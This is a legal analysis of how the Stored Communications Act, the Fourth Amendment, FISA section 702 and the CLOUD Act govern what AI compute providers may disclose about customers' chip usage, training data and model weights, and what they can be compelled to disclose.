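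Compute providers are less exposed to the ruling than social media companies are. A provider that bills by the chip-hour and promises not to look at customer data has little business use for it, and one that offers confidential computing may be unable to see it. A provider that used data from its customers' workloads to improve its own AI models would be much more exposed. The ruling also mainly concerned content, so its effect on billing records is uncertain. According to GMSR's *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court*, a law firm's page on the case, the California Supreme Court agreed in September 2024 to review the decision, and the parties finished their written arguments in January 2025.

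### The provider that wants to tell Commerce

Suppose the provider in the worked example runs a public cloud. It notices the 20,000-chip rental, estimates the computation at 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and wants to tell the Commerce Department who the customer is. The customer has paid on time and nobody suspects it of a crime.

The provider has received no subpoena, order or warrant, and the customer hasn't consented, so neither the exception for legal process nor the one for consent applies. The provider could tell the Commerce Department in general terms what records it keeps and where to send legal process. It could not name the customer to help the department draft a subpoena, because that would disclose a record.

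The exception for running the service covers disclosures that are "necessarily incident" to it, such as giving an address to a company that delivers equipment. The provider can run these chips without telling Commerce. An ordinary, paid-for training run also does not threaten the provider's rights or property. If the remote risk that the model later causes harm and damages the provider's reputation were enough, almost any disclosure would qualify.

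In an emergency, a provider may disclose records only if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury and that the danger requires disclosure without delay. A general belief that powerful AI models are dangerous does not meet this test. The Center for Democracy & Technology points out that a national emergency declared by the president under sanctions law does not meet it either. Salgado and Litt add that Congress could have written an exception for presidential emergencies into the SCA but did not.

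The other exceptions more clearly do not apply. The report would have nothing to do with child abuse, and Commerce is a governmental entity but not a foreign government. Even a Commerce regulation ordering the report might not make the disclosure lawful, since Salgado and Litt argue that a regulation cannot override a statute.

The provider can still keep the records, ask the customer what it is training, and refuse further business if the contract allows. It can also ask the customer to contact Commerce directly, because section 2702 does not restrict what customers reveal about their own work.

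If the provider told Commerce anyway, the customer could sue under the SCA. In *Rosenow v. Facebook, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California, 2025), Rosenow sued Facebook and Yahoo for disclosing his private communications to federal agencies. His criminal appeal had produced the ruling that preserving an account is not a seizure. The court dismissed an earlier version of his complaint in March 2024 but let him amend it, and he filed a new version that May.

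### The same customer with different facts

#### Evidence of an imminent attack

Now suppose a customer's former employee sends the provider convincing documents showing that the customer will use its rented machines tomorrow to shut down a hospital's systems. Patients could die, and waiting for a subpoena could take too long. The provider may give the government the customer's name, address, payment details and recent logins, as long as they relate to the emergency. It may also disclose any relevant content that it has and can read. It should leave out unrelated material, such as the accounts for the customer's other projects.

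The test is what the provider believed in good faith, so its belief does not have to be correct. The danger must be to people, though. If the documents showed a plan to steal $50 million from a bank without hurting anybody, the emergency exception would not apply, however urgent the matter. The text does not use the word "imminent", although lawyers often describe the exception as requiring imminent danger. Even so, a model that someone might use to make a weapon next year could pose a serious danger without requiring disclosure today.

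#### Consent in the contract

Suppose instead that the customer signed a contract containing the sentence "The provider may report any training run above 10^25 FLOP to the Commerce Department, including the customer's identity and the number of chips used." The provider could then report such a run, because the customer has consented to exactly this disclosure. The customer is the company, so its employees would not each have to consent.

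A vaguer clause would be much less reliable. A contract that lets the provider share information "as permitted by law" does not clearly give consent to a disclosure that the law permits only with consent. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) makes a similar point about the Fourth Amendment, under which the value of a customer's agreement to terms of service depends on how specific and clear the terms are.

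A group of providers could use such clauses to build a voluntary reporting scheme without any new law. Customers that disliked the scheme could use a provider outside it, which limits how much it would reveal. The SCA does not define lawful consent, so if the government forced every provider to include the clause, customers could argue that they had no real choice and their consent was not "lawful".

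#### A breach of the terms of use

Many contracts forbid illegal or harmful uses. According to Lu, Amazon's acceptable-use policy prohibits activities such as fraud, violence and terrorism, and reserves the right to investigate suspected violations. Google's cloud policy also prohibits distributing viruses. A breach normally lets the provider suspend the customer, but doesn't automatically let the provider inform the government.

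Whether a provider may report a customer's breach under the exception for protecting its own rights or property depends on whom the breach hurts. If the customer paid with stolen cards or broke into the provider's systems, the provider could report it to the police to protect its property. If the customer paid in full but said it would run a finished model and then trained a new one, the provider could protect itself by ending the contract or suing, and a report to the Commerce Department would add little protection. The provider could argue that the exception also covers its contractual rights, but it would still have to show that telling the government was a necessary part of defending them.

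A provider that discovered the breach by searching the customer's files also faces a constitutional issue. The Fourth Amendment does not restrict a private company searching for its own reasons, but it does apply to a company acting as the government's agent. In a case about child abuse material on Facebook, a federal appeals court accepted the company's statement that it had "an independent business purpose" for monitoring its platform. Lu thinks a compute provider enforcing its own terms could claim the same purpose. That claim would be harder to make for a provider that began inspecting training data only because a new law required it. The issue hardly arises for chip-hours, which a provider can count without searching the customer's files.

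### What the largest providers promise

A contract can restrict a provider more tightly than the SCA does. Lu compared the policies of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Amazon says it does not access or use customer content without consent, and discloses content only when the law or a binding government order requires it. Microsoft denies its staff access to customer data by default, responds only to valid legal process, and says it gives no government its encryption keys or the ability to break its encryption. Google's looser terms allow it to process customer data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services, although a separate Google guide rules out giving governments "backdoor" access to that data.

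Amazon's promise appears to be stricter than the statute about emergencies. The statute's emergency exception lets a provider choose to disclose content, but a provider that has promised to disclose content only when legally required may have given up that choice. A customer that wants its provider to act quickly in an emergency should check that the contract allows it.

These promises protect content better than records. Amazon's covers "customer content", which would include training data and weights but not the number of chips rented. Only the SCA prevents the provider from telling a government agency the size of a developer's cluster, and nothing in the SCA prevents it from telling a competitor. A developer who reads the promise might not realise this. The developer could ask for a clause that also covers usage records. Such a clause would be most useful to the tenant of a custom-built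 data centre, because the SCA may not apply there.

All three providers also offer confidential computing, and Microsoft and Amazon let customers keep their own encryption keys. When these measures keep a provider from reading a customer's data, the provider can't volunteer it, even if its contract would allow that.

### AI prompts and outputs as content

Many customers rent chips to run AI models for the public, so the provider's machines also carry what those models' users type. Pfefferkorn, in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that both the user's prompts and the model's answers are contents of electronic communications under the SCA. She notes that courts have for more than 20 years treated the exchange between a web browser and a website's server as an electronic communication, even though no human is at the server's end. Courts have also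 treated search queries as content, and a prompt is much like a search query.

*Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about prompts, based on the history of the statute. The government seems to agree, at least in practice. Pfefferkorn describes a warrant application for one user's ChatGPT records in which a Homeland Security agent cited the SCA's rules on content, though she admits that the agent may have copied the wording from a template for email warrants. The question is still open in court, and *Colorado Lawyer* found no reported decision directly addressing whether a conversation with a chatbot is a protected communication.

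If this view is right, a company that runs a chatbot may not volunteer its users' conversations to anyone, private or public, unless an exception applies. A compute provider that stores those conversations would probably have the same duty.

### Proposals to rewrite the statute

The SCA turned 40 in 2026, and the website Lawfare marked the anniversary with six papers on reforming it and related surveillance laws. Pell and Salgado's paper bears most directly on compute providers. They propose defining "processing services", which current law leaves undefined, to reflect modern computing. They also propose clarifying that key exceptions in section 2702 allow providers to disclose information but do not require them to, and they would require a warrant whenever the government compels a provider to hand over content.

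A definition that expressly included rented chips would settle the argument about bare-metal clusters. Congress would also have to define "to the public" to settle the status of a single-tenant data centre.

*The Stored Communications Act at 40* (Pervaiz, 2026) notes that the SCA's definitions of covered services shape other laws, including section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which the government collects foreigners' communications from American companies. Broadening those definitions to cover more compute providers would stop them from volunteering customer records, but it could also make it easier for the government to compel their help under those other laws.

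Two of the other papers propose giving providers and their customers more chance to object. *Harmonizing ECPA to Close Gaps and Increase Statutory Coherence* (Cooper, 2026) proposes giving providers an explicit right to challenge surveillance orders under the SCA. Daskal would require the government to approach a business customer before its provider, with exceptions such as when the business is itself under suspicion. Brookings reports that this is already the Justice Department's written policy. Under such a requirement, an AI developer would have a chance to contest the scope of a demand before its cloud company handed anything over.

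PolicyRisk's *Email Privacy Act* summarises a bill before Congress that Senators Mike Lee, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, proposed in June 2026. The bill would generally require a warrant for stored communications, and would confirm that a provider may tell a customer about a government demand unless an existing exception prevents it. The summary lists no new exception that would let a provider volunteer customer records to an agency. Congress would have to add one for the provider in the worked example to be able to call Commerce.

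## What subpoenas, court orders and warrants can compel

A provider that may not volunteer customer records must still hand them over when investigators bring the right legal document. Section 2703 of the SCA sets out which document they need for each kind of information. A subpoena is easy to get but yields only basic facts about the customer. A court order takes more proof and yields the remaining customer records. A warrant takes the most proof and is the usual way to get content. For some kinds of information, the Fourth Amendment requires more proof than the statute does, and courts have extended this requirement to more kinds of information since 2010.

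### The three rungs

| Document | Who approves it | What investigators must show | What a compute provider hands over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | A prosecutor, grand jury or agency, with no judge beforehand | Relevance to the inquiry (the SCA adds no test of its own) | Name, address, login times, IP addresses, start date and length of service, types of service, means of payment |
| Court order | A judge | Specific facts giving reasonable grounds to believe the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation | All other customer records, such as chip numbers, hours of use and cluster readings |
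| Warrant | A judge or magistrate | Probable cause, and a particular description of what they want | Content, such as code, training data and model weights |

Each document can also compel disclosure of everything that a lower one can. An agency can issue an administrative subpoena only where a statute gives it that power. Prosecutors normally draft grand jury subpoenas, which generally need only a reasonable possibility that the material is relevant.

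According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, investigators could get any customer record with a subpoena until 1994, when Congress limited subpoenas to a short list of records and raised the standard for court orders. In 2001, Congress added session times, temporary network addresses, and card and bank account numbers to the list.

A provider that receives a court order can promptly ask the court to narrow or cancel it if the request covers an unusually large amount of information or would be an undue burden. The customer cannot sue a provider for complying with the terms of a subpoena, court order or warrant.

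As written, section 2703 also lets investigators get content from a remote computing service with a subpoena or court order if they notify the customer first, though another section lets them delay the notice. An article on Lawfare traces the weaker protection for stored data to 1986, when wiretaps were the government's main method of surveillance and Congress saved its strictest rules for them.

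### The 20,000-chip customer under investigation

Suppose a rival developer tells the FBI that the customer in the worked example trained its model on stolen source code. Agents send the provider a preservation request, and a prosecutor serves a grand jury subpoena. The subpoena requires the provider to disclose the customer's name and address, when it started renting, when its staff logged in and from which IP addresses, and which bank account it paid from.

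The subpoena probably does not cover the number of chips a customer rented. The statute's list includes "types of service utilized", which would cover the fact that the customer rented an H100 cluster but not the size of the cluster. The list also includes "session times and durations". That phrase appears beside telephone connection records, so it more naturally means the times when someone was logged in, though a prosecutor might argue that it covers the hours each machine ran.

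The prosecutor can get around this by subpoenaing the customer's bank, because the SCA restricts demands made to the provider but not those made to the bank. The bank's records could show that the customer paid the provider $216 million. The agents could divide this by a typical price per chip-hour to estimate how many chip-hours the customer rented.

The prosecutor needs a court order to get the actual figures. Suppose the rival's logs show someone downloading its code in February, and subpoenaed records show that the download went to an address the customer's staff used. These specific facts make the timing and scale of the customer's work relevant. The provider would then have to disclose the number and type of chips, the hours billed and any cluster readings it kept. The agents could use these to calculate the same 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP as before and see whether training began soon after the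 download.

None of this proves what the customer trained on. To get the training data, the agents need a warrant, which requires showing a judge a fair probability that the provider's machines hold evidence of the crime. The warrant must also describe what they are looking for. A warrant for "files matching the stolen code" would be much safer than one for "everything on the 20,000 chips". The provider's own staff usually retrieve the material, since the statute doesn't require an officer to be present.

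Section 2703's subpoenas, court orders and warrants are of little use to an official who has no crime to investigate. Suppose the Commerce Department wants to know how large the customer's training run is. The court order requires an ongoing criminal investigation, and a search warrant normally requires evidence of a crime. At best, the department could use a subpoena, if a statute authorized one for this purpose, and that would get the customer's name but not its chip-hours. The department could still ask the customer for the information, or demand it from the customer under another law, because section 2703 governs only demands to providers.

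### How the Constitution raises the floor

Since the 1960s, the Supreme Court has generally held that a Fourth Amendment search occurs when the government intrudes on a reasonable expectation of privacy. If obtaining a record is a search, investigators usually need a warrant for it, even where the SCA requires less.

In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they give to a company, a rule called the third-party doctrine. *United States v. Miller* (1976) concerned a bank customer's cancelled cheques and deposit slips. The Court reasoned that the customer had voluntarily revealed them to the bank's employees, and so took the risk that the bank would pass them on. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the numbers a telephone subscriber dialled.

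The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) points out that the doctrine, read broadly, would leave a vast amount of digital information unprotected. A 1986 Senate report on the law that contains the SCA had already warned that data held by an outside computer operator might have no constitutional protection.

The courts began to narrow the doctrine in a case about email. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the government needs a warrant to make an internet provider hand over a customer's emails, even though the provider's terms allowed it to look at them. The ruling binds courts in only four states. But Pfefferkorn says technology companies have routinely insisted on warrants for content since then, which leaves the government little opportunity to use the SCA's option of getting content by subpoena. OpenAI's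 policy requires a warrant or its equivalent before the company discloses what users typed. xAI's policy is vaguer and mentions "a subpoena, court order, or warrant".

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) extended the protection to some customer records. Police investigating a string of robberies had used SCA court orders to get records of the cell towers that a suspect's phone connected to. The Supreme Court held that they needed a warrant for seven days or more of these records. It declined to apply the third-party doctrine because the records revealed an unusual amount about a person's life, and because phone users don't really choose to share them, since phones are indispensable and create the records automatically.

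### *Chatrie v. United States*

The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) goes further than *Carpenter* by covering even brief periods, as well as data that users chose to let a company collect. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Police had footage of him apparently talking on a phone, but no suspect. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the phones near a certain place at a certain time.

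The warrant was for Google's Location History, a log that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres. Google first gave the police anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union in the hour around the robbery. The police chose nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, including those outside the 150-metre radius. Finally, Google named three users, including Okello Chatrie.

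The trial court thought the warrant plainly unconstitutional but admitted the evidence because the officers had relied on it in good faith. An appeals panel held that there had been no search, and the full appeals court later split 7–7 on that question.

The Supreme Court held 6–3 that the police had carried out a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the six, found that Location History was more precise than the cell-tower records in *Carpenter* and more clearly the user's own, since people consult and edit it like a journal. The Court refused to exempt short periods, because even two hours of location data can reveal a trip to a psychiatrist or a political rally. It gave little weight to the fact that users had to switch the feature on, because nearly everything people do on a smartphone requires a similar step.

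Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but would abandon both the expectation-of-privacy test and the third-party doctrine. He would instead ask whether the government searched someone's "papers" or "effects", the terms used in the Fourth Amendment. He considered the Location History data to be Chatrie's property because Chatrie could edit, export and delete it, and Google had promised to protect it from unauthorised access.

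Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, signed the majority opinion but would also have held that the second and third steps were unconstitutional. The warrant let the police decide whose data to examine more closely. They had first asked for extra data and names for all 19 users, and shortened the list only because Google insisted.

Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that Chatrie had voluntarily given Google his location, and so took the same risk as the bank customer in *Miller*. He asked why people should have more privacy in their location than in their bank records, which can also reveal their doctors, donations and religion. He warned that the ruling could spread to Amazon purchases and search histories. In a part of the dissent that Justice Clarence Thomas joined, Alito also objected that the decision would not affect Chatrie's conviction, and that Google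 had since moved Location History onto users' own devices. Justice Amy Coney Barrett did not object to *Carpenter* or to the Court hearing the case, but agreed with Alito that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed his public movements.

The Court left the appeals court to decide whether police had probable cause at each step and whether the warrant was specific enough. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), from the University of North Carolina's School of Government, predicts that the good-faith rule will keep the evidence against Chatrie admissible however the appeals court decides those questions.

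### Are chip-hours like a person's location?

A compute provider's customer could cite *Chatrie* to argue that its usage records deserve the same protection. If a court agreed, an SCA court order would no longer be enough to obtain records of chip-hours, and investigators would have to show probable cause.

The Fourth Amendment can protect a record that a company made for itself. The phone companies in *Carpenter* created their records for business reasons, such as finding weak spots in their networks, and most phone users did not know the records existed. The government would say that the provider created the records for its own billing, but that alone would not defeat the argument.

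Usage records could also reveal when a developer started work on a new model, how many attempts it abandoned and when it began preparing for a launch. Like location data, they let investigators examine any customer's past activity without choosing a target in advance. A company as rich as Meta can build its own clusters, but a smaller developer may have no realistic alternative to renting.

Still, the government has the stronger case. The Court protected location data because it reveals people's families, health, politics and religion, while the number of chips a company rents mostly reveals its business plans. Customers also share their usage much more voluntarily than people share their location. A customer that spends weeks negotiating a price per chip-hour knows that the provider will count the hours, and wants the count to be accurate. The bill is much like the deposit slips in *Miller*,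 which the Court has not overruled.

Before *Chatrie*, Lu concluded that the Fourth Amendment probably would not protect usage logs and records of computing purchases. Several appeals courts have held that it does not protect IP addresses. *Chatrie* does not seem to change this. Gorsuch's approach would probably lead to the same result, because a customer cannot edit or delete the provider's billing records or keep the provider from using them.

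Detailed machine readings are a harder case. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they used a thermal imager to detect heat coming from a home. Power readings from a rented cluster similarly let an outsider infer what is happening inside. But *Kyllo* depended heavily on the special status of the home, and the provider takes its readings for maintenance. An individual would have a better argument than a company. If someone runs a private AI assistant on one rented chip, minute-by-minute readings could show when that person wakes up, goes to bed and is away from home.

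### Encrypted data and model weights

Content has a much stronger claim to protection. The majority in *Chatrie* compared Location History with emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which users reasonably view as their own even when Google stores them. *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud*, an analysis of the ruling by the law firm WilmerHale, predicts that courts will be more likely to protect material the more a user treats it as their own, or the more it reveals about their personal activities. A developer treats its weights as its own. It also controls access to them and can delete them, so they should qualify as "effects" under Gorsuch's approach too.

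The government could correctly reply that a company's dataset reveals little about anyone's private life if it is a collection of public web pages. But Lu points out that training data in fields such as health and finance often includes confidential information about identifiable people.

The government could also rely on the contract, because some courts have held that people who accept terms allowing a company to inspect their files lose their expectation of privacy in them. Lu describes two such cases, about child abuse material stored on Microsoft's OneDrive and on Dropbox. Other courts, including the one in *Warshak*, have refused to treat the terms as decisive. A developer has a stronger claim to privacy than OneDrive or Dropbox users, because cloud contracts usually leave customers in control of their data and contain no notice that the provider will search it for the police.

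Lawyers disagree about how much encryption strengthens a customer's claim to Fourth Amendment protection. Lu compares it to locking a briefcase, which courts have treated as evidence that the owner expected privacy. Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption cannot by itself create a reasonable expectation of privacy, because breaking a code is like translating a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment has never prevented the police from doing. His critics answer that nobody can guess a modern encryption key the way anyone can learn a language. The dispute matters less after *Chatrie*, because if the Constitution protects a customer's stored files even without encryption, investigators need a warrant for them either way.

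Encryption makes a bigger difference to what investigators can get with a warrant. If only the customer holds the keys, the provider can hand over the data only in encrypted form. Investigators must then either approach the customer, which alerts it to the investigation, or try to make the provider build a way to decrypt the data. Lu argues that forcing a company to write such code would probably violate the First Amendment, because code is a form of speech and the government generally cannot compel people to speak.

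### A demand for every customer above 10,000 chips

So far, the investigators have known which customer they were interested in. In a reverse search, they start with some behaviour and ask a company who was responsible. For example, they might tell a compute provider to name every customer that used more than 10,000 chips last month. The best-known kind of reverse search is a geofence warrant.

Investigators cannot use a subpoena to demand the names of customers who have used more than 10,000 chips. They can get a customer's name with one, but answering this demand would also disclose information about each customer's usage, and they need a court order for that.

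The agents can get a court order only if the list would be relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation. Suppose they have evidence that someone used this provider last month to train a model on stolen code, and the model's size suggests that training took at least 10,000 chips. The list would be an obvious lead. If the agents only want to know who is training large models, a court cannot issue the order.

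Whether the Stored Communications Act (SCA) authorises reverse searches is a fairly close question, even when agents are investigating a real crime. Section 2703 covers records about "a subscriber to or customer of" a service, which suggests that the government already has a particular customer in mind. Ohm (2026) argues in *Limiting Reverse Searches in the Stored Communications Act* that the SCA probably does not authorise reverse searches. But courts normally read the singular in a federal statute to include the plural, and investigators can identify a customer by description as well as by name.

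The Fourth Amendment is probably less of an obstacle. If the third-party doctrine still covers chip-hours, the demand is not a search of the customers, however many it names. The provider could object on its own behalf and would have a strong claim under *Patel* to a hearing before being penalized for refusing.

If courts did protect chip-hours, the agents would need a warrant, and it is unclear whether a warrant can ever authorize a reverse search. In 2024 the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi held that a geofence warrant was a "general warrant", one that leaves officers free to rummage for evidence. *Chatrie* did not settle the point. The agents could argue that their demand is far narrower than a geofence, because very few customers rent 10,000 chips, while more than 500 million people had turned on Location History. The innocent companies on the list could reply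 that the agents had no reason to suspect any of them in particular.

The demand would also miss a culprit that had split its order among enough providers.

A reverse search of content would be much harder. If the agents asked for "every customer whose training data includes this file", the provider would have to search all its customers' storage, and could not read anything the customers had encrypted. The agents would certainly need a warrant, and customers could object that it was a general warrant.

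The Homeland Security warrant for a ChatGPT user's records was also a reverse search. According to the Congressional Research Service, agents in September 2025 were looking for a suspect in a child exploitation case whom they knew only by an online username. The suspect had told an undercover investigator about asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek, so the agents obtained a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify the user who had entered that prompt.

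That warrant concerned one person, but Pfefferkorn points out that a company able to find one account from a prompt could probably find many. She warns that such warrants could multiply as geofence warrants did. Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, and they eventually made up over a quarter of all the US warrants it received.

Ohm proposes adding a section to the SCA that would ban reverse searches by default. At first it would allow only geofence warrants, under conditions as strict as those for wiretaps. The demand for every customer with more than 10,000 chips would then be unlawful even with a warrant.

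### Secrecy orders and the customer's chance to object

A customer may never find out about any of these demands. The government does not have to tell a customer when it obtains records or uses a warrant to obtain content. The provider may tell the customer unless a court forbids it. Under section 2705 of the SCA, a court can issue a secrecy order if it has reason to believe that notice would endanger someone, cause a suspect to flee, lead someone to destroy evidence or intimidate witnesses, or otherwise seriously jeopardise an investigation.

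Lieberfeld and Richards (2023), in *Fourth Amendment Notice in the Cloud*, object that this lets the police search people's private papers under warrants those people never learn about. Businesses have the same complaint. David Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, explained the problem in a podcast interview, Rozenshtein, Kris and Patja's *David Kris on Data Proxies for Clients of Cloud Service Providers* (2024). If agents come to take the servers in a company's basement, the company knows and can send its lawyers to court. A judge might narrow the demand, or appoint someone independent to remove confidential legal advice before investigators see the files. If the same files are in the cloud and a secrecy order is in place, the company has no chance to ask a judge for these protections.

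Providers cannot easily intervene on a customer's behalf. Cloud companies promise to try to notify customers of demands, but they cannot do so when a secrecy order forbids it. Microsoft sued in Seattle to assert its customers' rights, but the court held that it had no standing to assert them because they belonged to the customers. A bill that the providers supported passed the House of Representatives but not the Senate.

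Notice would be especially useful to an AI developer, whose most valuable product could fit on a single drive. The weights of a model with 405 billion parameters take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A developer that knew about the warrant could ask the judge to limit who handled the copy, where they kept it and when they destroyed it. A provider might not think to ask, or might not know which files were valuable.

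Kris's solution is a *data proxy*, a trusted outsider such as a retired judge whom the customer appoints by contract before any demand arrives. The proxy would be able to defend the customer's rights in court while keeping the investigation secret from the customer. Kris (2026), in *Data Proxies for the Stored Communications Act*, sets out a bill to make this work:

1. The government serves the provider with a demand and a secrecy order.
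2. The provider asks the court for permission to notify the customer's proxy.
3. The court agrees if it finds it more likely than not that the proxy is trustworthy, will obey the secrecy order and will not let the news reach the customer.
4. The proxy can then assert the customer's legal rights, including by going to court.

Kris also thinks customers and providers could set up proxies under current law, though they would face difficult questions about notice and standing. He does paid work for cloud companies but says they did not commission his original paper.

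The plan's main weakness is that the proxy cannot consult the customer once a demand arrives. A retired judge could spot an overbroad warrant, but might not know that a folder with a dull name contains the only copy of an unreleased model. The customer would have to explain such things in advance and keep the explanation up to date, which would be a small expense for a company spending $216 million on chips.

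### National security letters

The FBI can use a national security letter to get a few records without a judge or a grand jury in investigations of international terrorism and foreign spying. A senior FBI official must certify that the records are relevant to such an investigation. Under section 2709 of the SCA, the FBI can request a customer's name, address, length of service and telephone toll billing records. The letter cannot compel content. The FBI can forbid the recipient to reveal the letter by certifying that disclosure could cause certain harms, such as a danger to national security. The recipient can ask a court to review the ban.

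For the 20,000-chip customer, a letter would yield less than an ordinary subpoena, because the records it can demand don't include bank details or login addresses, let alone chip-hours. A compute provider might not have to answer a letter at all, because Section 2709 applies to communication services and doesn't mention remote computing services. Most compute providers are remote computing services if the SCA covers them.

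### Section 702 after its expiry

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act gave intelligence agencies much broader powers to collect from American providers the communications of foreigners abroad. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the agencies' general procedures for up to a year at a time. The agencies did not need a separate order for each target and could direct companies to assist them.

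The agencies could lawfully target a foreign AI laboratory that rented the 20,000 chips from abroad if they expected its communications to contain foreign intelligence, but they could not lawfully target an American company renting the same chips.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act applied to "electronic communication service providers", a term that already included remote computing services. In April 2024 Congress widened the term to cover any other service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to transmit or store communications, with exceptions for places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. The change made little difference to public clouds, which were already covered, but it mattered more for a landlord that only houses a developer's own chips. The Stored Communications Act probably does not cover such a landlord, but because the landlord has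 access to the equipment, the 2024 change let the government order it to help with surveillance.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to agree on a renewal. But existing directives stay in force until their own expiry dates, and the court reportedly approved another year of collection in March 2026. A provider with a directive under that approval may therefore still have to obey it in December 2026. The provider remains protected from lawsuits for complying, and the court can hold it in contempt if it defies an order to comply. Some lawmakers feared that companies would use the lapse to stop cooperating, but *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that advocates on all sides expected any legal challenge to ultimately fail.

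Without new legislation, the agencies will generally need a court order for each target once the existing approvals expire. They will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and a privately owned foreign AI laboratory might be neither.

A bill from Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Mike Lee, a Republican, would bring the programme back with a narrower definition of the companies that must help. It would require officials to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' communications. Wiley Connect's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* reports that the bill would also restrict government purchases of Americans' personal data from brokers and extend parts of the 1986 law that contains the SCA to more service providers.

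## Demands that cross borders

In most of the cases so far, the provider, its servers, its customer and the investigators were all in the United States, but each could be in a different country. A Japanese developer might rent chips in Norway from an American company and then come under investigation in India. Each country may have its own law on who can see the developer's data, so an order that binds the provider in one country may require it to break the law in another.

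### The Microsoft Ireland case

In December 2013, a judge in New York issued a warrant under the Stored Communications Act for a Microsoft customer's emails as part of a drugs investigation. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States but refused to hand over the emails, which were stored in Dublin. It argued that Congress had not given these warrants force abroad. The government answered that Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails without leaving the United States, and that such a warrant works like a subpoena, which covers whatever the recipient controls.

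A federal appeals court in New York sided with Microsoft in 2016, but judges elsewhere disagreed. *Legal Access to the Global Cloud* (Schwartz, 2018) describes a Pennsylvania case about Google in which the court held that any invasion of privacy would happen in the United States, where Google would disclose the data. Schwartz thinks both courts overlooked how the two clouds worked. Microsoft kept a foreign customer's data in one place, while Google split files into pieces and constantly moved them between data centres around the world. A large training cluster is more like Microsoft's cloud, because its chips are usually on one site.

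The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear the Microsoft case, but before it ruled, Congress passed the *CLOUD Act* (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, 2018). The act requires providers to disclose content and customer records in their "possession, custody, or control", whether these are inside or outside the United States. The Court then dismissed the case as moot.

The Act did not change the documents or standards of proof required to get the data, as Daskal points out in *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act* (2026). Agents who want chip-hour data from a cluster in Ireland still need a court order and a criminal investigation, just as they would for a cluster in Ohio.

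The reach of a US demand now depends on whether the provider is subject to US jurisdiction and controls the data. A foreign company that does enough business in the United States may meet the first condition. Control is harder to establish if an independent foreign company manages the data and holds the keys, an arrangement that Schwartz calls a "Data Trust" cloud. Choosing an American provider's European data centre doesn't by itself protect the data from US demands. Balsillie Papers' *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* (2026) cites Microsoft's testimony to the French Senate in June 2025 as evidence that American providers can't guarantee that foreign customers' data will stay beyond the reach of US legal process.

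### Objecting because of foreign law

The CLOUD Act lets a provider ask a court to cancel or narrow a demand that conflicts with foreign law, but only if:

- the demand is for content
- the provider reasonably believes that the customer is not a "United States person" and does not live in the United States
- disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement in force and gives providers similar rights to object.

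The provider normally has 14 days to file. While the court decides, the provider must preserve the data but generally does not have to hand it over. The court weighs factors including both governments' interests, the penalties the provider could face abroad, the customer's connection to the United States, and whether investigators could get the information in a less damaging way.

This procedure doesn't cover customer records, such as chip-hours. For records, and for conflicts with the laws of countries that have no agreement, a provider has to rely on comity, the respect that courts traditionally show for other countries' laws. Congress didn't change the judge-made rules on comity or resolve any uncertainty about whether they apply to warrants.

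Schwartz worries that the Act encourages know-your-customer checks that reduce users' privacy. A provider can hardly argue that its customer is foreign unless it knows who and where the customer is. In a $216 million rental the provider probably knows this, but whether the customer counts as foreign may depend on which company signed the contract. Any corporation incorporated in the United States counts as a United States person, so a French developer that rented through a Delaware subsidiary could lose the benefit of the procedure.

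### Agreements that let foreign governments ask directly

The second half of the CLOUD Act deals with demands from foreign governments. The SCA generally stops an American provider from giving content to foreign police, who traditionally had to ask the US government for help under a mutual legal assistance treaty, which can take months. An executive agreement under the CLOUD Act removes this restriction, so the foreign authorities can serve an order under their own law directly on the provider.

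Each order must concern serious crime and name a specific person, account or other identifier. A court or other independent authority must be able to review it. The foreign government may not target Americans or anyone in the United States. These conditions would rule out a British request for "every customer above 10,000 chips" or a request from a regulator who only wanted to know about a large training run.

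Two agreements are in force as of December 2026. According to Lawfare, the United Kingdom signed one in 2019 that took effect in 2022, and Australia signed one in 2021 that took effect in 2024. The Justice Department has to renew its approval of each agreement every five years. It renewed its approval of the British agreement in November 2024, and the Australian agreement, signed on 15 December 2021, is due for renewal this month.

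Talks with the European Union and Canada have produced no agreement. The latest European entry on the U.S. Department of Justice's *CLOUD Act Resources* page is a March 2023 announcement that negotiations had resumed. DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026), a paper from the Atlantic Council's digital research lab, reports that people close to the European talks described them as well advanced before the change of US administration in 2025 and frozen since. Microsoft supported the paper, took part in the workshops behind it, and would avoid considerable legal trouble if an agreement were reached, but Daskal also describes the talks as stalled.

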